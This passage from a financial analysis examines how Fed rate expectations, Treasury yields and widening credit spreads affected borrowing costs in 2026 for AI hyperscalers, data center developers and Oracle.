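The Fed next meets on 8–9 December. On 4 December, futures prices implied a roughly 95% chance that it would raise its rate by a quarter point, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A reading from earlier that day, listed among the headlines on EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week’s Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026), put the chance of a quarter-point rise at 92.6%, of a larger rise at 7.4%, and of no change at zero. Both readings came from the FedWatch tool run by the exchange operator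 CME.

At the end of October, the estimated chance of a December rate rise was about 71%. As confidence in a rise grew in the second half of November, the ten-year yield fell from 5.15% on 13 November to 4.94% on 27 November. ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026) reported that the minutes of the October meeting, released between those dates, signaled further rises, but they did not stop the fall in the yield.

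Part of the explanation is that investors already include a rise they expect in the average they work out for the next ten years. A long yield moves when their expectations change. In late November, their view of the years after the rise seems to have changed. *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives two accounts of the change. CNBC described investors as buying bonds as insurance against a fall in shares. The network's economics reporter, Steve Liesman, objected that in that case investors should have sold bonds when shares rallied, and they hadn't. He concluded, "The market thinks growth is starting to slow." A weaker economy would eventually lead the Fed to cut rates, as in the last row of the worked example.

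Matthew Hornbach, a bond strategist at Morgan Stanley, argued that fairly mild bad news could lower yields because a ten-year yield near 5% already reflected expectations of strong growth. He estimated that this yield implied economic growth of about 5.5% a year for a decade, before adjusting for inflation. If AI investment fell short and the Fed cut rates deeply, his team expected the yield to be near 3.5% by the end of 2027, about 1.5 percentage points below its main forecast.

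The gap between two-year and ten-year yields partly supports Liesman. The two-year yield was 4.46% early in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). By 4 December it had risen 34 basis points to 4.80%, while the ten-year yield had risen only 18. This pattern would appear if investors expected more Fed rises soon but didn't expect the higher rate to last for ten years. Still, the ten-year yield's late-November fall was small and brief, and by 3 December the yield had recovered more than half of it.

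The next day's jobs report made both accounts plausible again. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected an increase of at least 85,000. Traders cut the number of further rate rises they expected in 2027 from three to two, and the ten-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, according to Xinhua. But AI shares also fell sharply that day. Mortgage News Daily's *Huge Miss in Payrolls, But Lower Unemployment* argues that the weakness in shares probably did more to keep bond prices up than any strength in the bond market itself. That explanation is closer to the insurance story than to Liesman's.

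### Why yields were high, apart from AI

When a reporter asked Warsh in September why the ten-year yield had reached 5%, he named economic growth, the war with Iran, and the hyperscalers' competition for capital. Roytburg (2026) points out in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* that Warsh did not mention the federal deficit, the explanation most bond investors give. Investors also had reasons to be unsure about the Fed.

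**Inflation and the war.** The Fed aims for 2% inflation, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). PGIM reported a rate of 4.1% for May. Oil prices had eased by late June, after the United States and Iran opened a 60-day window for peace talks, but renewed tensions over the summer pushed energy prices back up. Fed staff estimated PCE inflation at 3.8% in August and attributed it to tariffs, energy and other input costs, and more expensive technology goods. A new statistical method later lowered the August figure to 3.6%. Under the same method, October's rate was 3.8%, up 0.2 percentage points from August.

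High inflation can raise long-term yields because investors expect prices to keep climbing, or because they expect the Fed to respond with higher rates. Inflation-protected Treasuries help distinguish the two. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real yield, the return on top of inflation. On 3 December the ordinary ten-year Treasury yielded 5.07% and the protected one 2.93%. The difference, 2.14 points, is roughly the average inflation investors were allowing for over the next decade, so they were not pricing in ten years of inflation near 4%. Most of the rise in long yields before the July and September meetings was also in real yields. The war seems to have affected long yields mainly by convincing investors that the Fed would keep rates high enough to bring inflation down.

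**Stronger growth** also raises real rates. By October official statisticians had revised growth for the first half of the year from 1.8% to 2.4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). Warsh added that the economy appeared to have grown even faster in the third quarter, with consumer spending probably rising at a rate above 3%. In his opening statement at the September press conference (Federal Reserve, 2026), he had said he would be "hard-pressed to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive". If a policy rate of 3.6% wasn't slowing the economy, the neutral rate, which neither stimulates nor restrains it, may be higher than investors had assumed. They would then expect higher short rates for the whole decade, which would raise the ten-year yield substantially. Growth is partly tied to AI, since high-tech investment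 was leading the increase in business spending.

**Deficits.** When the government spends more than it collects, it has to sell more Treasuries, and buyers may demand a higher term premium to hold them. Deficits usually change slowly, so this argument explains why yields were high better than why they rose by three quarters of a point in fifteen weeks. The September minutes mention a narrower problem, uncertainty about how the Treasury would carry out a program to buy back some of its bonds. Warsh did not answer a question about the deficit, in keeping with his view that the budget is a matter for Congress.

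**Uncertainty about the Fed.** President Trump has long demanded lower rates, and the September rise risked putting Warsh at odds with him (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). If investors thought the Fed would give in, they might expect lower short rates for a while but want a higher premium against later inflation, and long yields could rise on balance. There is little sign of this: the Fed's market manager reported in September that measures of longer-term inflation expectations were stable, and the 2.14-point gap in December suggests the same. There is more evidence of ordinary uncertainty about policy. Investors had less information to guide their forecasts, with a new chair, no forward guidance and a committee that split 9–3 in July, and the manager noted considerable uncertainty about policy at longer horizons.

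Roytburg also reports that the bond manager PIMCO attributed most of the rise in yields to the Iran conflict and to investors' changing estimate of how willing Warsh was to raise rates. If PIMCO is right, the Fed strongly influenced long yields over the summer even though it did not change its own rate until September.

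## What lenders charge AI borrowers above the Treasury yield

Treasury yields are the same for every company that borrows on a given day, but the credit spread depends on the company and on how many investors want its bonds. In 2026, AI borrowers paid wider spreads as well as higher Treasury yields.

### How banks price a new bond

A company that wants to sell bonds hires banks to find the buyers. The banks first look at the company's existing bonds, which trade every day, to see what spread those pay over Treasuries. A new bond usually has to pay slightly more, because otherwise an investor could just buy an old one. The extra yield is called the new-issue concession. So:

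**yield on a new bond = Treasury yield + spread on the company's existing bonds + new-issue concession**

The banks then announce a spread they expect to be generous, and investors send in orders. If the orders far exceed the bonds on offer, the banks lower the spread until they think a further cut would drive away too many buyers. The cover ratio is the value of the orders divided by the amount sold. It tends to exaggerate demand, since investors who expect to get only part of their order ask for more than they want.

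### Meta's October 2025 sale

On 30 October 2025, Meta's shares fell by as much as 14% because stock investors disliked its AI spending plans, according to Treasury & Risk's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom with Bond Sale* (2025). Meta planned to sell about $25 billion of bonds, the longest of them at roughly 140 basis points over Treasuries, according to investingLive's *Meta bond sale drew $125 billion of demand. Gulp* (2025). Bond investors placed about $125 billion of orders, beating the record of $120 billion that the pharmacy company CVS Health had set in 2018, as Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025) reports. Even though Meta raised the sale to $30 billion, orders were 4.2 times that amount, and its banks cut the spread on the 40-year bond from 140 basis points to 110, which saves Meta $13.5 million a year until 2065.

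The final terms come from Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025):

| Bond maturing in | Amount ($bn) | Treasury yield | Spread (basis points) | Borrowing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.0 | 3.726% | 50 | 4.226% |
| 2032 | 4.0 | 3.901% | 70 | 4.601% |
| 2035 | 6.5 | 4.097% | 78 | 4.877% |
| 2045 | 4.5 | 4.635% | 88 | 5.515% |
| 2055 | 6.5 | 4.657% | 98 | 5.637% |
| 2065 | 4.5 | 4.657% | 110 | 5.757% |

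The 40-year bond has a coupon of 5.75%, and buyers paid $998.88 for each $1,000 of face value. That discount raises the yield to 5.757%, which is the 4.657% Treasury yield plus 1.10 percentage points. Meta owes $258.75 million a year in interest on this bond and $1.54 billion a year on all six. The spreads over Treasury yields account for about $250 million of that total, or one sixth.

On the 30-year bond, the concession was 4 basis points. Meta's existing bonds due in 2054 traded at 94 basis points over Treasuries, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*. The new bond's yield of 5.637% is therefore the 4.657% Treasury yield plus 0.94 percentage points for that spread and 0.04 for the concession. The concession costs Meta $2.6 million a year on $6.5 billion of bonds, and even that may have been more than Meta needed to pay, since The DESK's *Origination*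 shows that spreads on the new bonds narrowed after they had been trading for a while.

Meta's spread was lower in October 2025 than a year earlier, so some of the widening in 2026 only reversed that fall. PitchBook reports that Meta sold a 40-year bond in 2024 with a 5.55% coupon and a spread of 130 basis points, so the Treasury yield then must have been about 4.25%. Over the following year, the Treasury yield rose by 0.4 percentage points while Meta's spread fell by 0.2.

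### What a similar deal cost in 2026

Meta sold another $25 billion of bonds on 30 April 2026. Nearly all of the six parts had wider spreads than in October, and orders peaked at $96 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026).

Two financings for Meta data centers allow a closer comparison. In October 2025, investors lent $27 billion to the vehicle behind Meta's Hyperion campus. In July 2026, they lent $12.55 billion to another vehicle, Sopaipilla Investor, for a Meta data center in El Paso, Texas. Viviane Gosselin, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, called the second deal almost a replica of the first, according to Zhao Ying's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, a Chinese report based on the Financial Times.

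Sopaipilla owns 80% of the El Paso project and Meta owns the rest. The bonds mature in 2048 and are backed by 20 years of rent from Meta, starting in 2028. Meta faces a steep penalty if it leaves early and must cover construction costs above 105% of the original budget. But the lenders have no direct claim on the buildings or equipment, and Meta can leave without a penalty if a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months. S&P rates the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

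The El Paso bonds yielded about 7.5%, or 275 basis points more than the ten-year Treasury, according to Li Jia, in *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In early talks, some investors had wanted a spread about 40 basis points wider than Hyperion's in October. On the day of the sale, Hyperion's existing bonds traded at a spread about 50 basis points narrower than the new ones. (Li also gives 50 basis points as the increase in the total yield since the October deal. That is probably the increase in the spread, because Treasury yields had risen by about as much on their own.)

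The ten-year Treasury yield rose 65 basis points, from 4.10% on 30 October 2025 to about 4.75% in late July 2026. With the spread 40–50 basis points wider, the rise in Treasury yields would account for about three fifths of the increase in borrowing costs. For a bond due in 2048, the share was probably closer to half, because yields on very long Treasuries rose less. In the year to 30 October 2026, the ten-year yield rose by 84 basis points and the 30-year yield by 65.

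The wider spread costs $50–63 million a year on $12.55 billion. The project has to bear that cost, and it pays the lenders from Meta's rent.

The El Paso deal also suggests how large concessions had become. If its bonds were equivalent to Hyperion's, the concession was about 50 basis points, compared with 4 on Meta's own 30-year bond in October. But work in Texas was at an earlier stage, and Brill writes that lenders increasingly prefer completed projects to those still under construction. Some of the 50 basis points probably compensated investors for that risk.

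### Fewer orders for each bond

The cover ratio on hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly 5 in February 2026 to below 2 in July. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports these figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Over the same months, the ratio for all investment-grade bonds (those rated BBB-minus or higher) fell by only about half a point.

| Sale | Amount ($bn) | Cover ratio |
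|---|---|---|
| Oracle, September 2025 | 18 | 4.9 |
| Meta, October 2025 | 30 | 4.2 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 25 | 3.8 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Aon (insurance broker), September 2026 | 13.5 | 4.8 |

The Oracle ratio uses the peak orders of nearly $88 billion reported in Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). The sources disagree about the ratio for Amazon's sale, though both show a sharp drop from its March sale. Ma gives 2.5, down from 3.2, while the Swiss bank UBS gives 1.6, down from 3.4, according to Dong Jing's *AI发债潮仍在继续，但市场正变得“更加挑剔”*. One possible reason for the difference is that orders peak early and then shrink as the banks lower the spread, but that can't explain why UBS has the higher figure for March. Amazon had to offer 18–21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds.

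Investors had also been losing money on new technology bonds. Spreads normally narrow within days on about two thirds of new US investment-grade bonds, which gives the first buyers a quick gain. But in the summer of 2026, spreads widened after the big technology deals. The spread on Amazon's ten-year bond rose by as much as 7 basis points in the days after the July sale, and Nvidia's by about 5 in its first week, according to Li Jia's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

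Small moves like these are expensive for holders of long bonds. Oracle sold 30-year bonds at 125 basis points over Treasuries in September 2025, and five weeks later they traded at 158, according to PitchBook. If Treasury yields had stayed the same, that widening would have cut the bonds' price by about 4.5%, most of a year's interest. The spread widened even though investors had ordered 4.9 times the amount Oracle sold across the whole sale. Investors who held the bonds through that widening will ask for a bigger concession next time.

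The banks changed how they sold the bonds for the El Paso deal, giving more to pension funds and insurers and less to short-term traders. Attracting these long-term buyers required a larger concession on yield. The deal's cover ratio was below the market average, but its spread narrowed soon after the sale. In August, Alphabet offered extra yield and also reassured investors that the sale would be its last in the US market that year.

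### Two markets for corporate bonds

By September, highly rated companies were borrowing on different terms depending on whether investors associated them with AI. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that BNY described the concession on Alphabet's August sale as large. Aon, by contrast, attracted $65 billion of orders in September for $13.5 billion of bonds to fund an acquisition, and its banks cut the spread on the 30-year part by 35 basis points. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said that some AI borrowers with double-A ratings were paying close to what triple-B companies pay.

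Reuters reports an average spread of about 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers, using Goldman Sachs data, and 78 for the whole investment-grade market, using an ICE BofA index. The market average includes the AI borrowers. Eufinger and Sakasai estimate that AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the market, which would put the average for all other borrowers at about 71 and widen the gap from 37 basis points to 44. Part of the gap comes from maturity, because AI companies sell longer bonds than most borrowers, and longer bonds pay wider spreads whoever sells them, as the table of Meta's bonds shows.

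The overall average spread hardly moved, which is the best evidence against a general credit problem. At the end of November, Brill put it in the high 70s, about where it had been in September, and wrote that the supply of AI debt had not affected the broader market. The steady average is good evidence that AI borrowing had not raised other companies' spreads. It is much weaker evidence about the AI companies' own spreads, because a rise of 30 basis points in theirs alone would lift the average by only 4.5 basis points.

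Brill also says demand for corporate bonds held up in general because many buyers care more about the total yield than the spread, and investment-grade yields were higher than they had been for about 80% of the past decade. High Treasury yields made borrowing more expensive, but they probably also kept spreads narrower.

Investors were still lending to AI companies. Meta's first euro bond sale, in early November, drew a record order book. Even so, Meta paid 1.4 times what Alphabet had, according to *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026). The ratio presumably compares spreads, because the total yields of two companies with such high credit ratings would not differ by 40%.

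According to a Goldman note relayed by the financial blog ZeroHedge, hyperscalers made five deals worth $67 billion in about a week from 29 October. If that is right, the apparent slowdown in bond sales after the summer had ended by then. Brill's company totals show no foreign-currency bonds for Meta, so they seem to omit at least part of this borrowing.

### Why spreads widened when few lenders feared default

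Portfolio managers told Reuters that they were not worried about the big AI companies defaulting. A rough calculation supports their view. If lenders expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, and the extra 37 basis points on AI debt compensated them only for default risk, they would have to expect an additional 0.6% chance of default every year, or about 6% over a decade. Few investors seem to think Alphabet or Meta is that risky, and lenders had other reasons to charge more.

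Funds limit how much they lend to any one company. A $10 billion fund with a 2% limit can hold at most $200 million of Meta's debt, however safe Meta is. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said that some institutions were nearing their limits once they counted the debt of data center vehicles together with that of the companies behind them. The hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds grew from 2% in 2024 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. When the usual buyers reach their limits, the borrower has to offer a yield high enough to attract others.

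Investors also couldn't tell when the next bond sale would come. *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that credit strategists complained of "poorly telegraphed" AI borrowing. A fund that buys Amazon's bonds in March loses money if Amazon returns in July and pays a wider spread, because the older bonds then fall in price. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said that such surprise sales undermine confidence and raise the cost of later deals. The banks may have made this worse. According to Li, they began leaving the largest technology deals out of their weekly forecasts to avoid making investors nervous in advance.

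The hyperscalers sold a lot of very long bonds, which relatively few investors buy. By late May, these companies accounted for 13% of the year's ten-year corporate bonds in dollars but more than 30% of the 30-year ones, according to Karoui's PIMCO note, *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*. Their 30-year spreads widened relative to their ten-year spreads, which did not happen at other nonfinancial companies. If investors had mainly feared default, there would be less reason for the widening to be concentrated where the companies had sold the most bonds. UBS found in July that spreads on several long technology bonds had widened by 20–50 basis points since the bonds were sold, and it expected long-term spreads to widen by another 10–15 over the next six months.

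Slok doesn't think supply is the only cause. In September he pointed out that insurance against hyperscaler defaults had become more expensive, while insurance on banks, the largest group of bond issuers, had not. He concluded that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' credit quality, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. UBS also mentions doubts about when AI spending will pay off, and Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that he couldn't see what return the companies would earn on their investment.

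These explanations overlap. A lender can be confident that Meta will repay and still expect the company to have much more debt and a lower credit rating in ten years, which would reduce the price of its bonds. Supply better explains the pattern across maturities. Slok's argument is a reason to doubt that spreads would return to their 2025 levels if the companies merely paused their bond sales.

### Did Meta really pay more than 7%?

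In early October, AFP reported that even Meta had to offer more than 7% a year and that riskier data center companies had offered more than 9%. AFP did not specify the deal or maturity for either figure.

The El Paso bonds due in 2048, at about 7.5%, fit AFP's figure for Meta, but Sopaipilla issued them, and Meta's own bonds had lower yields. At the end of September the 30-year Treasury yielded 5.64%, so a new 40-year Meta bond at the October 2025 spread of 110 basis points would have yielded 6.74%. A 7% yield would have required a spread of 136 basis points. AFP's statement is right for debt that depends on Meta's rent, but misleading if readers take it as the rate on Meta's ordinary bonds.

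Lenders were asking for a similar rate on another loan that relies on Meta's promise to pay. *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in late November the neocloud CoreWeave was arranging to borrow $4.5 billion at an expected 7–7.5%, backed by a contract with Meta. CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 18%. That makes AFP's 9% for riskier companies easy to believe but doesn't confirm it, because the yield on bonds already trading can differ from the rate on a new deal. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data center for Meta, made big concessions to get financing in September, but that doesn't confirm AFP's figure either.

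A bond's interest rate can also understate the cost of borrowing. On 1 December Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible bonds, due in January 2030, that pay only 0.75% a year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Investors accept the low interest because they can exchange the bonds for Amazon shares at $341.23 each, 30% above that day's price, and could profit if the shares rise.

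At 0.75%, Amazon owes $97.5 million a year in interest on these bonds. At the two-year Treasury yield of 4.80%, with no credit spread, it would owe $624 million. The difference adds up to about $1.6 billion over the roughly three years until the bonds mature. But Amazon is spending $1.39 billion of the money it raised on contracts that limit how much a conversion would dilute existing shareholders, and that cost offsets most of the interest saving.

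### Wider spreads without a Fed rate rise

The Fed left its rate unchanged from December 2025 until mid-September 2026. During those months, orders for hyperscaler bonds fell sharply, Amazon and Alphabet paid larger concessions, and investors in Meta's El Paso project got a much wider spread than investors in Hyperion had. The Fed may have contributed indirectly, since UBS lists interest-rate volatility among the reasons for weaker demand, and investors spent the summer guessing when a rise would come. Most of the other reasons concerned how much the companies were borrowing and for how long.

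A change in spread can matter more to a borrower than a Fed decision. The extra spread on the El Paso bonds equaled what eight to ten quarter-point Fed rate rises would add to the ten-year Treasury yield if investors expected each rise to last only two years.

Wider spreads may not discourage the borrowing that causes them. John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, asked in Chief Investment Officer whether companies that expect AI to return 30–50% would care about paying another 50 or 100 basis points. If they don't, he argued, bonds that look like a good deal now will be an even better deal later. Brill is already holding back cash, expecting cheaper bonds, and investors who wait leave fewer buyers for the next sale.

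## Which borrowers feel a rate rise, and how much

A fixed-rate bond locks in the borrower's interest rate, so how much a rate rise hurts a company depends on how soon it has to borrow again and how much cash it has left after paying interest.

### Fixed and floating debt

Most large corporate bonds pay a fixed rate. Bank loans, and many loans from private credit funds, carry a floating rate. The borrower pays a benchmark rate that stays close to the federal funds rate, plus a fixed margin, and the benchmark resets every one to three months. After a quarter-point Fed rise, a company with $4 billion of floating-rate loans soon owes another $10 million a year. It can arrange with a bank to swap its floating payments for fixed ones, but the fixed rate already includes the rises that investors expect.

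In the summer of 2026, companies selling ten-year bonds had to pay higher interest rates because Treasury yields rose, even though the Fed had not yet acted. Floating-rate borrowers' interest costs did not rise until September. When yields fell in October, borrowing became cheaper for companies selling new bonds, but floating-rate borrowers' costs did not fall.

If all rates rise by the same amount, the extra cost is:

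**extra interest per year = rise in rates × (new debt + refinanced debt + floating-rate debt)**

For a hyperscaler that sells long fixed-rate bonds, new debt is by far the largest of the three. A data center developer is more exposed to the other two. It typically takes out a short construction loan and replaces it with longer debt once a tenant is paying rent, so it has to borrow on current market terms at least twice for the same building.

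### The interest bill

The ten-year Treasury yield rose about one percentage point between late February and early December 2026. An extra point on the $229 billion of bonds in Brill's count costs $2.29 billion a year, or 0.3% of $750 billion of capex. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in the full year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), which would raise the extra cost to about $3 billion. Neither figure looks large enough to change anyone's budget, since Amazon alone added $20 billion to its spending plan in July.

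But the companies pay that extra interest every year until the bonds mature, and each year's new bonds add to it. The table assumes that all new bonds carry interest rates one percentage point higher than they otherwise would and that none mature within five years. In the last column, borrowing rises to $400 billion a year from the second year, the amount implied by Goldman's estimate that debt will fund a third of AI spending in 2027.

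| Year | Extra interest if companies borrow $229bn every year ($bn) | Extra interest if they borrow $400bn from year two ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 18.3 |

Even $18.3 billion is only 1.5% of the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect the companies to spend in 2027. The figures in the last column are also probably too high, since Brill expects that borrowing needs will start falling in 2028.

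The companies' total interest expense is growing mainly because they are borrowing more. TrendForce puts the five hyperscalers' combined interest expense at just over $10 billion in 2025, more than double the 2019 level. At a 5% rate, slightly less than Meta's average on its October 2025 bonds, the bonds sold in 2026 would add about $11.5 billion a year, roughly doubling the 2025 total. At 4%, they would still add $9.2 billion. Some of this interest will reduce profits only later, because accounting rules require companies to add interest paid during construction to the cost of the building and then deduct it as depreciation.

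The strongest companies can afford a rate rise. In 2025 Amazon and Alphabet alone generated about $304 billion of operating cash flow, about thirty times what all five companies paid in interest. TrendForce finds that average net leverage (debt minus cash, relative to earnings) is close to zero among hyperscalers rated A or higher.

Brill's comparison of debt and earnings gives a similar answer. At 5%, interest on the $365 billion of debt added since 2024 would be about $18 billion a year. The $323 billion of added earnings (EBITDA) is nearly 18 times that amount, a multiple lenders call the interest coverage ratio. At 6%, the ratio would be almost 15.

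Because EBITDA leaves out capex, these ratios are reassuring only if a company could stop building. Alphabet's lenders are relying on the company being able to cut planned spending and use the cash to repay debt. A company that has already signed contracts for most of its future spending has less room to do this.

### What different borrowers pay

The yields below come from different dates and maturities, so small differences between them mean little. The differences here are not small.

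| Borrower | Debt | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bonds due in 2066, August 2026 | 6.7–7.1% |
| Oracle | Bonds due in 2031, December 2026 | 8.5% |
| Applied Digital | One debt deal | up to 9.1% |
| CoreWeave | Loan backed by a Meta contract, November 2026 | 7–7.5% |
| CoreWeave | Its own bonds, November 2026 | 18% |

The Meta range comes from spreads that Sebastian Mallaby gave on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* (Patterson and Mallaby). One of Meta's shorter bonds paid 41 basis points over Treasuries, while its 2066 bond paid 140–180 over the 30-year Treasury, which had recently yielded 5.31%. (Mallaby put the total at "well over 7%", slightly more than his own spreads support.) The 30-year Treasury yielded 5.64% at the end of September, so the same spreads would put the 2066 bond's yield at 7.0–7.4%. AFP's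 figure of more than 7% for Meta may therefore have been fair for its longest ordinary bonds as well as for the El Paso deal, but it was much too high for Meta's shorter debt.

Applied Digital builds data centers and rents them out. In one deal it paid as much as 3.75 percentage points more than companies with similar ratings, or roughly 70% more interest, according to OODA Loop's *As A.I. Companies Borrow Billions, Debt Investors Grow Wary*. That works out to about 5.4% for similar companies and 9.1% for Applied Digital, consistent with AFP's report that riskier companies were paying above 9%. The premium equals fifteen quarter-point Fed rate rises passed on in full. For such a company, persuading lenders that its tenants will pay their rent matters far more than anything the Fed is likely to do.

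CoreWeave can borrow at a much lower rate when a strong customer backs the debt. Its $4.5 billion Meta-backed loan would cost nearly $500 million more a year at the rate investors would demand on CoreWeave's own credit, roughly 18%. CoreWeave would have to pay that higher rate only if it needed to sell new bonds without such backing.

A rate rise also takes a much larger share of a weak borrower's spare cash than a strong one's. One extra percentage point of interest on the $80 billion of bonds Alphabet sold in 2026 would cost it $800 million a year, or 0.5% of its 2025 operating cash flow. A hypothetical neocloud with $10 billion of floating-rate debt at 9% and $1.2 billion a year available for interest would owe $900 million and have $300 million left. One more point would cost it another $100 million a year, a third of what was left.

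### Oracle

Oracle is large enough to count as a hyperscaler, but its finances are much weaker than those of the other four. According to The Straits Times, in early October it had about $125 billion of debt, its cash reserves were shrinking every quarter, and a huge data center project in New Mexico might be delayed.

In July S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-minus, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook, as Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reports. Oracle's shares still rose 2.7% that Thursday. Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026) reports that bond investors were already pricing the debt closer to junk, the term for bonds below investment grade, and puts the company's AI data center spending at $250 billion.

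Moody's rates Oracle slightly higher. On 2 November it kept Oracle at Baa2, equivalent to BBB, and gave the same rating to a planned $10 billion bond sale, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But its outlook is negative, which means a downgrade is more likely than usual. One more cut by S&P would put its rating of Oracle below investment grade, while Moody's rating would still be above. Some insurers and pension funds might then have to sell Oracle's bonds, or at least stop buying them, and Oracle would lose some of its usual buyers just when it needed to borrow more.

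The clearest measure of investors' worry is the price of a credit default swap, a contract in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if a company defaults on its debt. The table lists swap prices beside the ten-year Treasury yield at about the same time. Axios gives the July price in dollars, and the other prices are converted in the same way.

| Date | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle debt | Ten-year Treasury yield |
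|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | under $60,000 | about 4.1% |
| July 2026 | $212,000 | about 4.75% |
| Mid-November 2026 | about $300,000 | 5.15% |
| 4 December 2026 | $384,870 | 5.02% |

The first and third prices come from *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critical analysis of Oracle's balance sheet, and the last from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarizes a Reuters story. Over the year the price of the insurance rose by over 3.2 percentage points, while the Treasury yield rose by about 0.9. In the last three weeks the two moved in opposite directions. If Oracle eventually had to replace all $125 billion of its debt at December prices, the rise in Treasury yields would add roughly $1.2 billion a year to its interest, and the rise in its credit spread, judging by the insurance, would add about $4 billion.

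Assuming again that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, December's price would mean a 28% chance of default within five years. That overstates the chance of default, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. Investors also treat Oracle as a bellwether for AI finance, so some buyers may want protection against an AI slump. But Oracle's bonds were priced for a similar risk. Those due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December, about 3.5 percentage points more than Treasuries.

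Dubitsky thinks both agencies are far too lenient. He would rate Oracle six notches lower, deep in junk. He puts its leverage at 9.3 times earnings and considers 3 times right for investment grade. He counts $135 billion of debt, $10 billion more than AFP did in October. The bond sale that Moody's rated would explain the difference if Oracle completed it. Koharki (2026) made a similar complaint in September in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

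His strongest evidence is Oracle's contracts. On top of its debt, Oracle has $300 billion of binding commitments for leases and equipment purchases. Customers have promised it $664 billion of revenue, but about 45% of that, or roughly $300 billion, depends on OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Oracle's commitments are therefore about as large as the revenue it expects from a single customer that is losing money. This makes Oracle's position different from Alphabet's, because Alphabet could respond to a bad year by building less, while Oracle would still owe rent and equipment payments.

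Moody's and S&P reasonably reply that many of Oracle's data centers are not open yet. Oracle takes on debt before the revenue arrives, so ratios based on today's earnings will look poor even if everything goes to plan. The case for an investment-grade rating therefore depends on customers paying what they promised. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached the record shown in the table.

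### How trouble spreads from weak borrowers to strong ones

Higher rates can hurt a company by weakening the businesses it depends on, as with Oracle and OpenAI. Even if Alphabet's own interest bill barely matters to it, it can still lose money when higher rates bankrupt a customer or supplier.

Leases are one way hyperscalers take on some of the risk of developers with weaker credit. A developer with little credit of its own can borrow to build a data center if a hyperscaler has signed a long lease, because lenders expect the rent to repay them. If the developer runs out of money before finishing, the hyperscaler doesn't get its data center on time and may have to pay to complete it, as Meta must in El Paso if costs run too far over budget. If the building opens but demand for AI has weakened, the hyperscaler still owes rent on space it doesn't need. Take-or-pay contracts for computing or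 electricity have the same effect, since the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

Chipmakers also support weaker companies by guaranteeing what their chips will be worth later. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes how these guarantees help neoclouds and AI developers borrow to buy the chips. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion against its chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth $400 million in three years. If higher rates push the neocloud into default and the lender sells the chips for $250 million, the chipmaker pays the missing $150 million. The danger is that many neoclouds would probably fail at the same time, all selling used chips into the same weak market while the chipmaker was losing sales of new ones.

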